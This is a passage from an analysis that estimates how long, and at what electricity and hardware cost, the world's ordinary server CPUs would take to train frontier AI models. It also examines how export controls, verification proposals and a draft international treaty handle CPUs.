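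There is only a guess at the training compute of Anthropic's Mythos, a 2026 model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model's abilities, quotes AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that training took around 10²⁷ FLOP, based on Anthropic's total computing power. The analysis found no reliable estimates for other recent models either.

When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose training compute is known. In tests on known models, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI labels a record in its database "Confident" if it should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, "Likely" for a factor of 10 and "Speculative" for a factor of 30. The apparent doubling of training compute from Grok 4 to GPT-6 Astra is well within such margins, and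 an undisclosed run could be larger than both.

### From operations to days

The time a pool of servers needs for a training run is:

**days = training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × available fraction × sustained fraction × 86,400)**

The available fraction is the share of capacity free for the job. The sustained fraction here accounts for time lost waiting for the network.

GPT-4 is a good test of the formula because its hardware is fairly well known. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the run took 90 to 100 days on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs. Their combined peak was 7.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, all of it available to the run. If the run sustained a third of that, its 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have taken 94 days.

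If ordinary servers have a combined peak of 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s and 5% of that reaches the training job, the pool does 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or 8.64 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. It would finish a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 58 days, and a run ten times as large in about 580 days. Halving the delivered share doubles the time, as does doubling the size of the run, so an error in the discounts matters as much as an error in the estimate of training FLOP.

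In the middle case for the actual servers, 40% of capacity is available and the job sustains 8% of that, or 3.2% of peak throughput. The share is 0.3% in the low case and 14.4% in the high case. The table combines each share with the corresponding estimate of peak throughput, for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. The cloud fleet has the 4, 7 or 10 million general-purpose servers estimated for Microsoft, and the enterprise has 2,000.

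| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of peak delivered | 0.3% | 3.2% | 14.4% |
| World: peak (EFLOP/s) | 1,781 | 5,636 | 10,709 |
| **World: time** | **5.9 years** | **64 days** | **7.5 days** |
| Cloud fleet: peak (EFLOP/s) | 145 | 541 | 1,231 |
| **Cloud fleet: time** | **73 years** | **1.8 years** | **65 days** |
| Enterprise: peak (EFLOP/s) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| **Enterprise: time** | **145,000 years** | **6,400 years** | **890 years** |

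For the world as a whole, the outer columns differ by a factor of almost 300. Most of that spread comes from the discounts. The outer columns combine the worst values of every input or the best values of every input, and either combination is unlikely.

The figure of 64 days for the world's servers is theoretical. Even if all the owners agreed to take part, no known method could spread one training run over 73 million servers at anything like this efficiency. The figure is still useful for judging scale, because it shows that the spare arithmetic of the world's ordinary servers over two months is about equal to one frontier training run.

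*One cloud fleet.* A single company controls this pool, so the comparison is less artificial, but the 1.8 years still covers only the arithmetic. In the earlier example with a 13-billion-parameter model, communication cancelled nearly all the gains from adding servers beyond the first thousand. A single run across millions of servers would therefore take far longer than 1.8 years unless it communicated much less.

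The time also depends on the type of processor. The 1.8 years is for a fleet of 7 million servers with the world's average mix, in which about a quarter of the cores have matrix units. The same number of servers without matrix units would need seven years. Amazon's fleet would fall in between, since Graviton chips have no matrix units and probably make up about half of its CPU capacity. If the average fleet stopped all other work, it would need about nine months.

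A single enterprise's two thousand servers would be too slow to train a frontier model, but they could train smaller ones. In the central case, training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens would take about seven hours, and the training that produced Fugaku-LLM would take 70 days. GPT-3 would take two years and GPT-4 about 134 years. Both would probably take longer than this, because they have many more parameters and the servers would have to exchange more data at each step.

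All these times are calculated as if the whole run were ordinary training on text. Recent models also go through a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. Epoch AI assumes that GPUs sustain 15 to 35% of peak in ordinary training but only 5 to 20% in reinforcement learning. The model makes its attempts by generating text, which is limited by memory speed on CPUs as well as GPUs, so the servers would also slow down during reinforcement learning.

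### The servers of each period and the largest run of the day

In 2012, the spare capacity of the world's servers could have trained AlexNet in about two seconds. By the end of 2024, their spare capacity would have needed two and a half months to complete the largest known training run. The next table applies the middle case's 3.2% to every period, so only the runs and the servers change.

| Largest known run | Training FLOP | Servers as of | Peak (EFLOP/s) | Time at 3.2% of peak |
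|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet* | 4.5 × 10¹⁷ | 2012 | 8 | 2 seconds |
| AlphaGo Zero | Over 10²³ | 2017 | 80 | Over 10 hours |
| GPT-3 | 3.15 × 10²³ | 2020 | 240 | 11 hours |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | End of 2022 | 430 | 18 days |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | End of 2024 | 2,200 | 76 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10²⁷ | End of 2026 | 5,636 | 64 days |

*AlexNet is the landmark of its year and not necessarily the largest run.

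The peaks for 2012 to 2020 are rough. They multiply the servers in operation by average cores and operations per cycle, at 2.4 GHz:

- 2012: 35 million servers with 10 cores each and 10 FP32 operations per cycle per core
- 2017: 42 million servers with 25 cores and 32 operations
- 2020: 50 million servers with 40 cores and 50 operations

CAICT's figure for 2021 suggests that the total for 2020 was closer to 320 EFLOP/s, which would shorten the time for GPT-3 from 11 hours to 9. The 2022 figure follows CAICT's counts, and the last two use the cohort method.

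The fixed 3.2% probably makes the early times too long, because it is easier to keep the arithmetic circuits busy in a server without matrix units. But the servers of 2012 also had slower network links, which would have made the times longer. Neither correction would change the overall picture, which is that the time rose by a factor of 3 million.

The reason is that training compute grew much faster than the servers' peak throughput. From AlexNet to GPT-6 Astra, training compute grew by a factor of 2.2 billion, or 4.7 times a year. This is close to the 4.4 times a year that Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives for notable models since 2010. The servers' peak throughput grew about 670-fold over the same 14 years, or 1.6 times a year.

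Training runs have grown mostly because developers spend more on them. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, which is about the yearly growth in compute.

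Developers have spent the money on larger clusters and longer runs. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, studied 500 systems and found that the performance of the leading ones grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, half from more chips and half from faster ones. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and says runs may stop getting longer after 2027.

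The number of ordinary servers depends on how much computing websites and businesses need, not on demand for matrix arithmetic, and it only doubled from 2012 to 2026. Cores per server rose about tenfold, and average operations per core per cycle rose 33-fold, mostly because of matrix units and 16-bit numbers.

Those matrix units also stopped the time from rising after 2024. The servers' peak grew 2.6-fold in two years as servers with AMX replaced older ones, while the largest known run only doubled in size. Without matrix units, the servers of 2026 would need about 250 days for GPT-6 Astra.

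The pause may not last, and it may partly reflect missing data. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed frontier models have been limited since early 2025. If the largest run had grown fivefold a year from Grok 3 onwards, it would have reached about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026, and the servers would need more than a year to perform it. Larger runs are under way. In April 2026, Elon Musk said that seven models were in training on xAI's Colossus 2, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, according to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). These parameter counts aren't enough to calculate training FLOP, which also depends on the number of tokens and how many parameters each token uses.

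Single AI data centers have overtaken the spare capacity of all the world's ordinary servers. In March 2025 the leading system was Colossus, xAI's first large data center, with 200,000 chips and a peak of 200 EFLOP/s. At 40% of peak, it could deliver 80 EFLOP/s to a training run, compared with about 70 from the servers' spare time. Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in November 2026, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents and could deliver 600 EFLOP/s, more than three times the servers' 180 EFLOP/s.

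Lee (2025) made a similar comparison in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, using GPT-4 as the unit. The largest AI data center at the end of 2025 could complete more than 20 runs of that size per month. In the central case, the world's general-purpose servers could complete about 22 per month a year later.

The final training run is also only part of a developer's computing. GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks its development probably took more in total, including experiments. OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. At the end of 2025 the company could use about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for research, training and serving customers. That is nearly four times the 450,000 H100s that would match the spare capacity of the world's ordinary servers at the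 end of 2026. So the servers could in principle match one large training run, but they would fall well short of meeting a frontier developer's total needs.

### Electricity and hardware per run

Grok 4 has the most detailed public estimate of the electricity and money used in training. Epoch AI multiplied the 246 million H100-hours by each chip's maximum power of 700 watts. It doubled the result to include other hardware, added 20% for cooling and power conversion, and assumed an average draw of three-quarters of the maximum. This gave 310 gigawatt-hours. Epoch AI estimated the cost at $490 million, whether it used rental prices of about $2 per H100-hour or the depreciation of purchased chips plus electricity.

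The table compares this with doing the same 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on ordinary servers. The new servers have matrix units and are used only for this work, so they sustain 8% of peak at 700 watts each. The existing servers do the work only in their spare time, so the calculation counts just the extra power they draw, about 150 watts each. Both estimates include 20% for cooling and power conversion.

| Hardware | Electricity (terawatt-hours) | Compared with Grok 4 |
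|---|---|---|
| H100s (Grok 4) | 0.31 | 1 |
| New servers with matrix units | 3.9 | 13 times |
| Spare capacity of existing servers | 10 | 33 times |

At peak, a new server with matrix units does half as many operations per joule as a server full of H100s. The gap widens to a factor of 13 because the CPUs sustain only 8% of their peak, while Epoch AI's estimates imply 57% for Grok 4. The gap is smaller if Grok 4 took fewer operations than Epoch AI estimates, or if CPUs use much less power while they wait for the network.

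Newer accelerators will widen the gap, since Pilz and colleagues found that the performance per watt of leading AI supercomputers improved by 34% a year.

For hardware costs, we can use IDC's average price of nearly $13,000 for a non-accelerated server:

1. At 8% of peak, the run takes 4.7 billion server-hours.
2. Spreading the price over 5.7 years gives 26 cents per hour.
3. Electricity adds about 11 cents per hour at 13 cents per kilowatt-hour, near the middle of the range Epoch AI assumed for Grok 4.
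4. The total is about $1.7 billion, 3.5 times the cost of Grok 4.

This estimate is probably too low. Servers with the fastest chips cost more than the average, and the calculation leaves out the fast network that training needs. It also assumes that the owner has other uses for the servers after the run. Buying servers just for a 100-day run would take nearly 2 million of them and cost $25 billion. The same run would need about 100,000 H100s, which would cost $3.6 billion at the price per chip implied by Pilz and colleagues' estimate for Colossus.

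A developer using spare server capacity would not have to buy hardware but would still have to pay for electricity. At 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, 10 terawatt-hours would cost between $0.8 billion and $2 billion. That is more than the total cost of training Grok 4, including chips, so a developer with access to accelerators has no financial reason to use ordinary servers, even if the servers are free.

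Epoch AI now reports that the cost of frontier runs is rising 3.5-fold a year, while its older study of 45 frontier models found a rise of 2.4-fold a year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which tracks Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, finds that the record cost of a single run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4. That is only about a doubling each year, so the cost of the most expensive known run has recently grown more slowly than the long-term trend, much like the size of the largest known run in FLOP.

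### Fewer operations for the same ability

Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same training FLOP, by improving the training data, the design of the model and the methods that refine it after the main training. In the formula, the training FLOP needed for a fixed ability therefore falls over time, even if the servers don't change.

Epoch AI's tests of its method for estimating training compute from benchmark scores included DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model from 2024. The model took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but its scores suggested 4.6 × 10²⁴. Some of the difference is probably noise, since the method is often wrong by a factor of two. But later models also benefit from better algorithms, so their scores suggest more compute than they used. Epoch AI declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's compute from its scores for this reason.

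More compute also doesn't guarantee a better model. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5 as OpenAI's flagship even though its training run was smaller. xAI's Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, but reviewers didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked the algorithmic improvements other developers had made.

The evidence from 2026 is less direct, because so few training figures are public. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. As of November 2026, the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Models without this training improved by 6 points a year. The new training method seems to have more than doubled the pace, although reasoning models also use more computation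 for each answer, which training FLOP doesn't include.

Mythos is a second, weaker case. Going by the title of *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, two months brought more improvement than eight months normally would. Yet Greenblatt guesses that the training run used 10²⁷ FLOP, which is roughly what the long-term trend in training compute would predict. Better methods could explain the faster progress, but so could a larger run than he guessed.

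If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, a model as able as GPT-4, which took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train in early 2023, would take about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP by late 2026. The large cloud fleet would need just over a day of spare capacity to train it, compared with 14 days for the original amount of computation. The enterprise with 2,000 servers would need 12 years instead of 134. If the requirement fell threefold a year, the enterprise would need about three years.

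Owners of ordinary servers benefit only from methods they know about. Developers use large amounts of computation on experiments to find out which methods work, and keep many of the results secret. Better methods also let developers with accelerators build more capable models with their own growing supply of computation. Ordinary servers can therefore reach the abilities of any past model with less and less computation, while the best new models improve faster than the growth in training FLOP alone would suggest.

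## How AI agreements and export rules treat server CPUs

Writers on AI governance usually leave server CPUs out of their proposals, and few have checked how much computing power this leaves out. The omission is reasonable for rules on frontier training, because a single run would take almost two years of a large cloud fleet's spare capacity. It is harder to justify for agreements that would ban much smaller runs. One such agreement, a draft treaty from November 2025, is unclear about whether CPUs count.

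### Why the proposals concentrate on AI chips

Sastry and colleagues wanted rules narrow enough to leave ordinary computing alone. Nearly every part of life now depends on computing, so monitoring it could expose personal information and trade secrets, and would give power to whoever does the monitoring. They estimated that data-center AI chips were less than 1% of the high-end chips (7-nanometer or better) made in 2022, and roughly 1 in 400,000 of all chips, so a rule on AI chips affects very few of the world's computers.

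The case for regulating only AI chips is stronger when chips are compared by throughput rather than by number. The AI chips sold from the start of 2022 to March 2023 had about the same combined peak throughput as all the world's server CPUs at the end of 2022. By the end of 2026, AI chips have roughly eight times the combined peak throughput of server CPUs, so a rule on a small number of chips covers most of the computing capacity in data centers.

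Other proposals cover only large AI projects. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) studies how governments could check compliance with rules on projects that use thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. A much lower threshold would affect consumers, because 100 high-end gaming GPUs have the same computing power as 33 H100s. A government that wanted to verify the use of tens of AI chips would also have to check that nobody had assembled 100 gaming GPUs.

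They also compared AI chips with the other things a developer needs, such as electricity, water and skilled staff. AI chips have few uses outside AI, so inspectors can account for them without looking into much unrelated activity. Inspectors could not do the same with server CPUs, because most of the work those CPUs do has nothing to do with AI.

Baker and colleagues define a large cluster by its computing power, so in principle enough CPUs could qualify. At peak, about 13,000 average general-purpose servers match the computing power of 1,000 H100s. In actual training, it would take about 64,000 servers, assuming they did no other work and sustained 8% of peak while the H100s sustained 40%. Few organizations apart from the large cloud companies have that many. The exemption is not settled. Baker and colleagues list "CPUs with powerful AI modules", older AI chips and high-end gaming GPUs among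 the edge cases that an agreement would have to decide.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warned against monitoring more than necessary. They cited an estimate that over 80% of data centers' power went to uses other than AI, so a rule covering every medium or large data center would mostly apply to sites with no AI chips. That estimate is already out of date, since Gartner forecasts that conventional servers will use only slightly more than half of all server electricity in 2026.

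Nobody seems to have tested the exemption against a count of CPUs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. It excludes CPUs and consumer GPUs from its analysis and leaves to further research whether such chips could be used to break an agreement. Of the eight, only the draft treaty includes export controls on chips not meant for AI.

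### How far the argument about gaming GPUs applies

The closest thing to a worked-out case for exempting CPUs is about a different chip. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a report on security hardware for AI chips, argue that an international agreement could probably exempt consumer GPUs. They give several reasons:

- The world probably has too few gaming GPUs for one buyer to build up a very large stock, and a buyer who tried would be conspicuous.
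- Major companies don't use them for large-scale AI even now, for legal and practical reasons.
- Governments could not realistically recall the GPUs that people already own, and restrictions on new ones would burden ordinary buyers for little benefit.

The world's 73 million general-purpose servers would be just as hard to recall. The economic argument is stronger for CPUs than for gaming GPUs. Aarne and Petrie note that gaming GPUs are arguably better value for AI than data-center GPUs, whereas a large training run would cost at least 3.5 times as much on ordinary servers as on H100s.

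The argument about stockpiles doesn't apply to server CPUs, because several cloud companies already own more than a million servers each and buy more every month for ordinary commercial reasons. Aarne and Petrie also think it unlikely that anyone will ever train very powerful models across large numbers of home computers, which lets them concentrate on data centers. But general-purpose servers are already in data centers, often with fast links between them. An exemption for CPUs therefore has to be justified by how slow and expensive they are for training.

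### Total processing performance and the US export rules

US export controls identify AI chips partly by a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

**TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bits per number**

Multiplying by the number of bits makes different number formats comparable, since a chip that works twice as fast on numbers half as long gets the same score for both. An H100 does 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, counting each multiply-and-add as two, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824.

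The largest Intel Xeon 6 with matrix units does 262 trillion 16-bit operations per second at a clock speed of 2.0 GHz. Its TPP is therefore about 4,194, just over a quarter of an H100's. The 96-core AMD processor in the Otus supercomputer, which has no matrix unit, has a TPP of 511. Intel's top server model of 2018 had a TPP of 120.

The October 2023 version of the US rule controlled chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and later rules have amended the controls. The Xeon is 13% below that limit at 2.0 GHz but would be slightly above it at 2.3 GHz. According to Scher and Thiergart, a chip's status under the rule also depends on its performance density (TPP divided by the area of the chip) and whether its maker markets it for data centers. Chips with a high performance density can be controlled at a lower TPP.

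The largest server CPUs are now in the range where the details of the rule matter, while most others are far below it. The rule also applies to each chip separately, so a company with a million chips just below the limit has no controlled chips, however large their combined capacity. This makes sense for a rule about what sellers may export, but a limit on training has to account for the total computing power someone has.

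President Biden's executive order on AI, also from October 2023, did use a cluster's total speed. According to Sastry and colleagues, it applied to clusters in a single data center with more than 10²⁰ operations per second and links faster than 100 gigabits per second. Reaching that speed in 16-bit arithmetic would take about 1.3 million average general-purpose servers, or 190,000 servers with two of the largest Xeons each. Microsoft's data centers averaged 20,000 servers in 2021. The threshold was so high that the order could exclude ordinary data centers without defining an AI chip. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

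### The draft treaty's much lower limit

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025), is meant to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a thousandth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP.

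It would also require owners to keep any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility, open to inspection. In TPP, the limit is 16 × 15,824 = 253,184. The table shows how many two-CPU servers would exceed it at peak.

| CPU | TPP per CPU | Servers needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Xeon Platinum 8180, 28 cores | 120 | About 1,050 |
| AMD processor in Otus, 96 cores | 511 | 248 |
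| Typical new CPU with matrix units, 75 cores | 2,949 | 43 |
| Largest Intel Xeon 6 with matrix units, 128 cores | 4,194 | 31 |

About 200 servers of the world's average mix would reach the permitted computing power. A company with 2,000 of them in one place would have about ten times that much.

Whether those servers count depends on which part of the text one reads. Scher and colleagues define AI chips as specialized circuits "designed primarily for AI computations", which would exclude CPUs, but they add that the term may include other hardware if people can effectively repurpose it for AI. In the notes on the definitions, they acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips and explain that the agreement relies instead on a cluster's total computing power. A cluster needs monitoring if its owner could configure the chips to train or run AI and their total computing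 power exceeds the limit.

The examples also support the broader reading because they include "every supercomputer". Japan's Fugaku runs entirely on CPUs and has a 16-bit peak of about 2,000 H100-equivalents. The 684 CPU-only servers in the Otus cluster together have 44 H100-equivalents, not counting the cluster's GPUs.

Countries would also try to avoid keeping AI and non-AI hardware in the same declared facilities, although the paper says that separating them may be more trouble than it is worth. The treaty would not restrict sales of non-AI chips between members, but it would restrict sales to countries outside the agreement. That restriction covers chips made with 28-nanometer technology or better, which includes all current server CPUs.

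Under a second test, a cluster also counts if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Many new servers have a terabyte of ordinary memory, so two of them would pass this test if ordinary memory counted. The word "accelerator" suggests that it doesn't, but an agreement that included CPUs would need to exclude it explicitly.

The limit of 16 would be stricter for CPUs than its purpose requires. Scher and colleagues chose it partly because 16 H100s, running at half their 8-bit peak, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. CPU servers with the same total 16-bit peak as those H100s would take about 12 years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP if they sustained 16% of it, assuming they reach 20% during arithmetic and lose a little time waiting for the network. A limit for CPUs could therefore be about six times as high without allowing more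 training.

However, the spare capacity of the large cloud fleet in the earlier comparison could complete 10²⁴ FLOP in about 16 hours if communication took no time. Communication would make the real time much longer, but the margin that makes CPUs unimportant for frontier training is a thousand times smaller at 10²⁴ FLOP. Exempting CPUs from a treaty with such a low limit therefore needs justification.

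### Why a fixed exemption gets out of date

Sastry and colleagues noted that ordinary and AI computing might become harder to separate, and recommended that regulators review their thresholds at least once a year. Scher and Thiergart also cautioned that frontier AI may not always need specialized hardware.

The TPP of Intel's top server chip has risen 35-fold since 2018, mostly because of matrix units. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could recognize AI chips by their specialized circuits for multiplying matrices and their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory. Many new Intel server CPUs have such circuits, but most still lack large amounts of that memory.

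Whether this undermines the exemption depends on what an agreement is meant to limit. Aarne and Petrie think it is enough to govern the most capable models at any given time. They argue that the developers with the most computing power will stay ahead and can use their models to protect others against weaker models. On this view, the exemption for CPUs is becoming safer, because the capacity of AI chips is growing much faster than that of server CPUs.

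The draft treaty is meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of AI ability, and the exemption is becoming less safe for that purpose. The peak throughput of the world's general-purpose servers grew by about half in 2026. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given ability to a third each year. Together, these trends would multiply the servers' effective training capacity by about 4.5 each year.

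The proposed treaty would restrict research on AI algorithms for this reason, which would leave mainly the growth in hardware. The head of the treaty's technical body could change the permitted cluster size immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it.

### The cost of including ordinary servers

Including CPUs would make an agreement far more work to run. The draft treaty requires a register of the chips in every covered cluster, listing their locations and, where available, serial numbers. Countries must update it at least every 90 days. Owners would need approval to move chips, and officials would have to supervise the destruction of broken or unwanted ones. The world installs about 15 million general-purpose servers a year and retires about 12 million. Not all of these servers are in clusters above the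 limit, but most American servers are now in large shared or hyperscale data centers.

Inspections would be intrusive as well. Scher and Thiergart point out that some data centers run governments' classified networks, so countries may refuse to admit foreign inspectors. In a cloud data center, inspectors would check machines that run many customers' databases, websites and payrolls. General-purpose chips that lack built-in security features pose a technical obstacle too. Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitoring of declared facilities to keep working as limits fall, but partly because they exclude these chips and consider only AI accelerators. Whether external monitoring devices could make up for the missing features is an open question.

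These objections are strongest against a register of every server. Aarne and Petrie argue that a register of data-center chips could have a fairly low threshold because it would cost little to maintain and would make it easier to extend oversight later if the risks proved greater than expected. They were writing about AI-relevant chips, most of which belong to a small number of companies. About half of the world's general-purpose servers belong to cloud companies, so a rule for the largest fleets would also involve few owners.

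A rule could also cover only CPUs with matrix units. This would exempt more than 50 million servers. In the central estimate, about 17 million servers, less than a quarter of the total, have matrix units, and those units provide four-fifths of the combined 16-bit peak. But nearly all of those 17 million servers are used for work unrelated to training AI, and they outnumber the world's accelerated servers.
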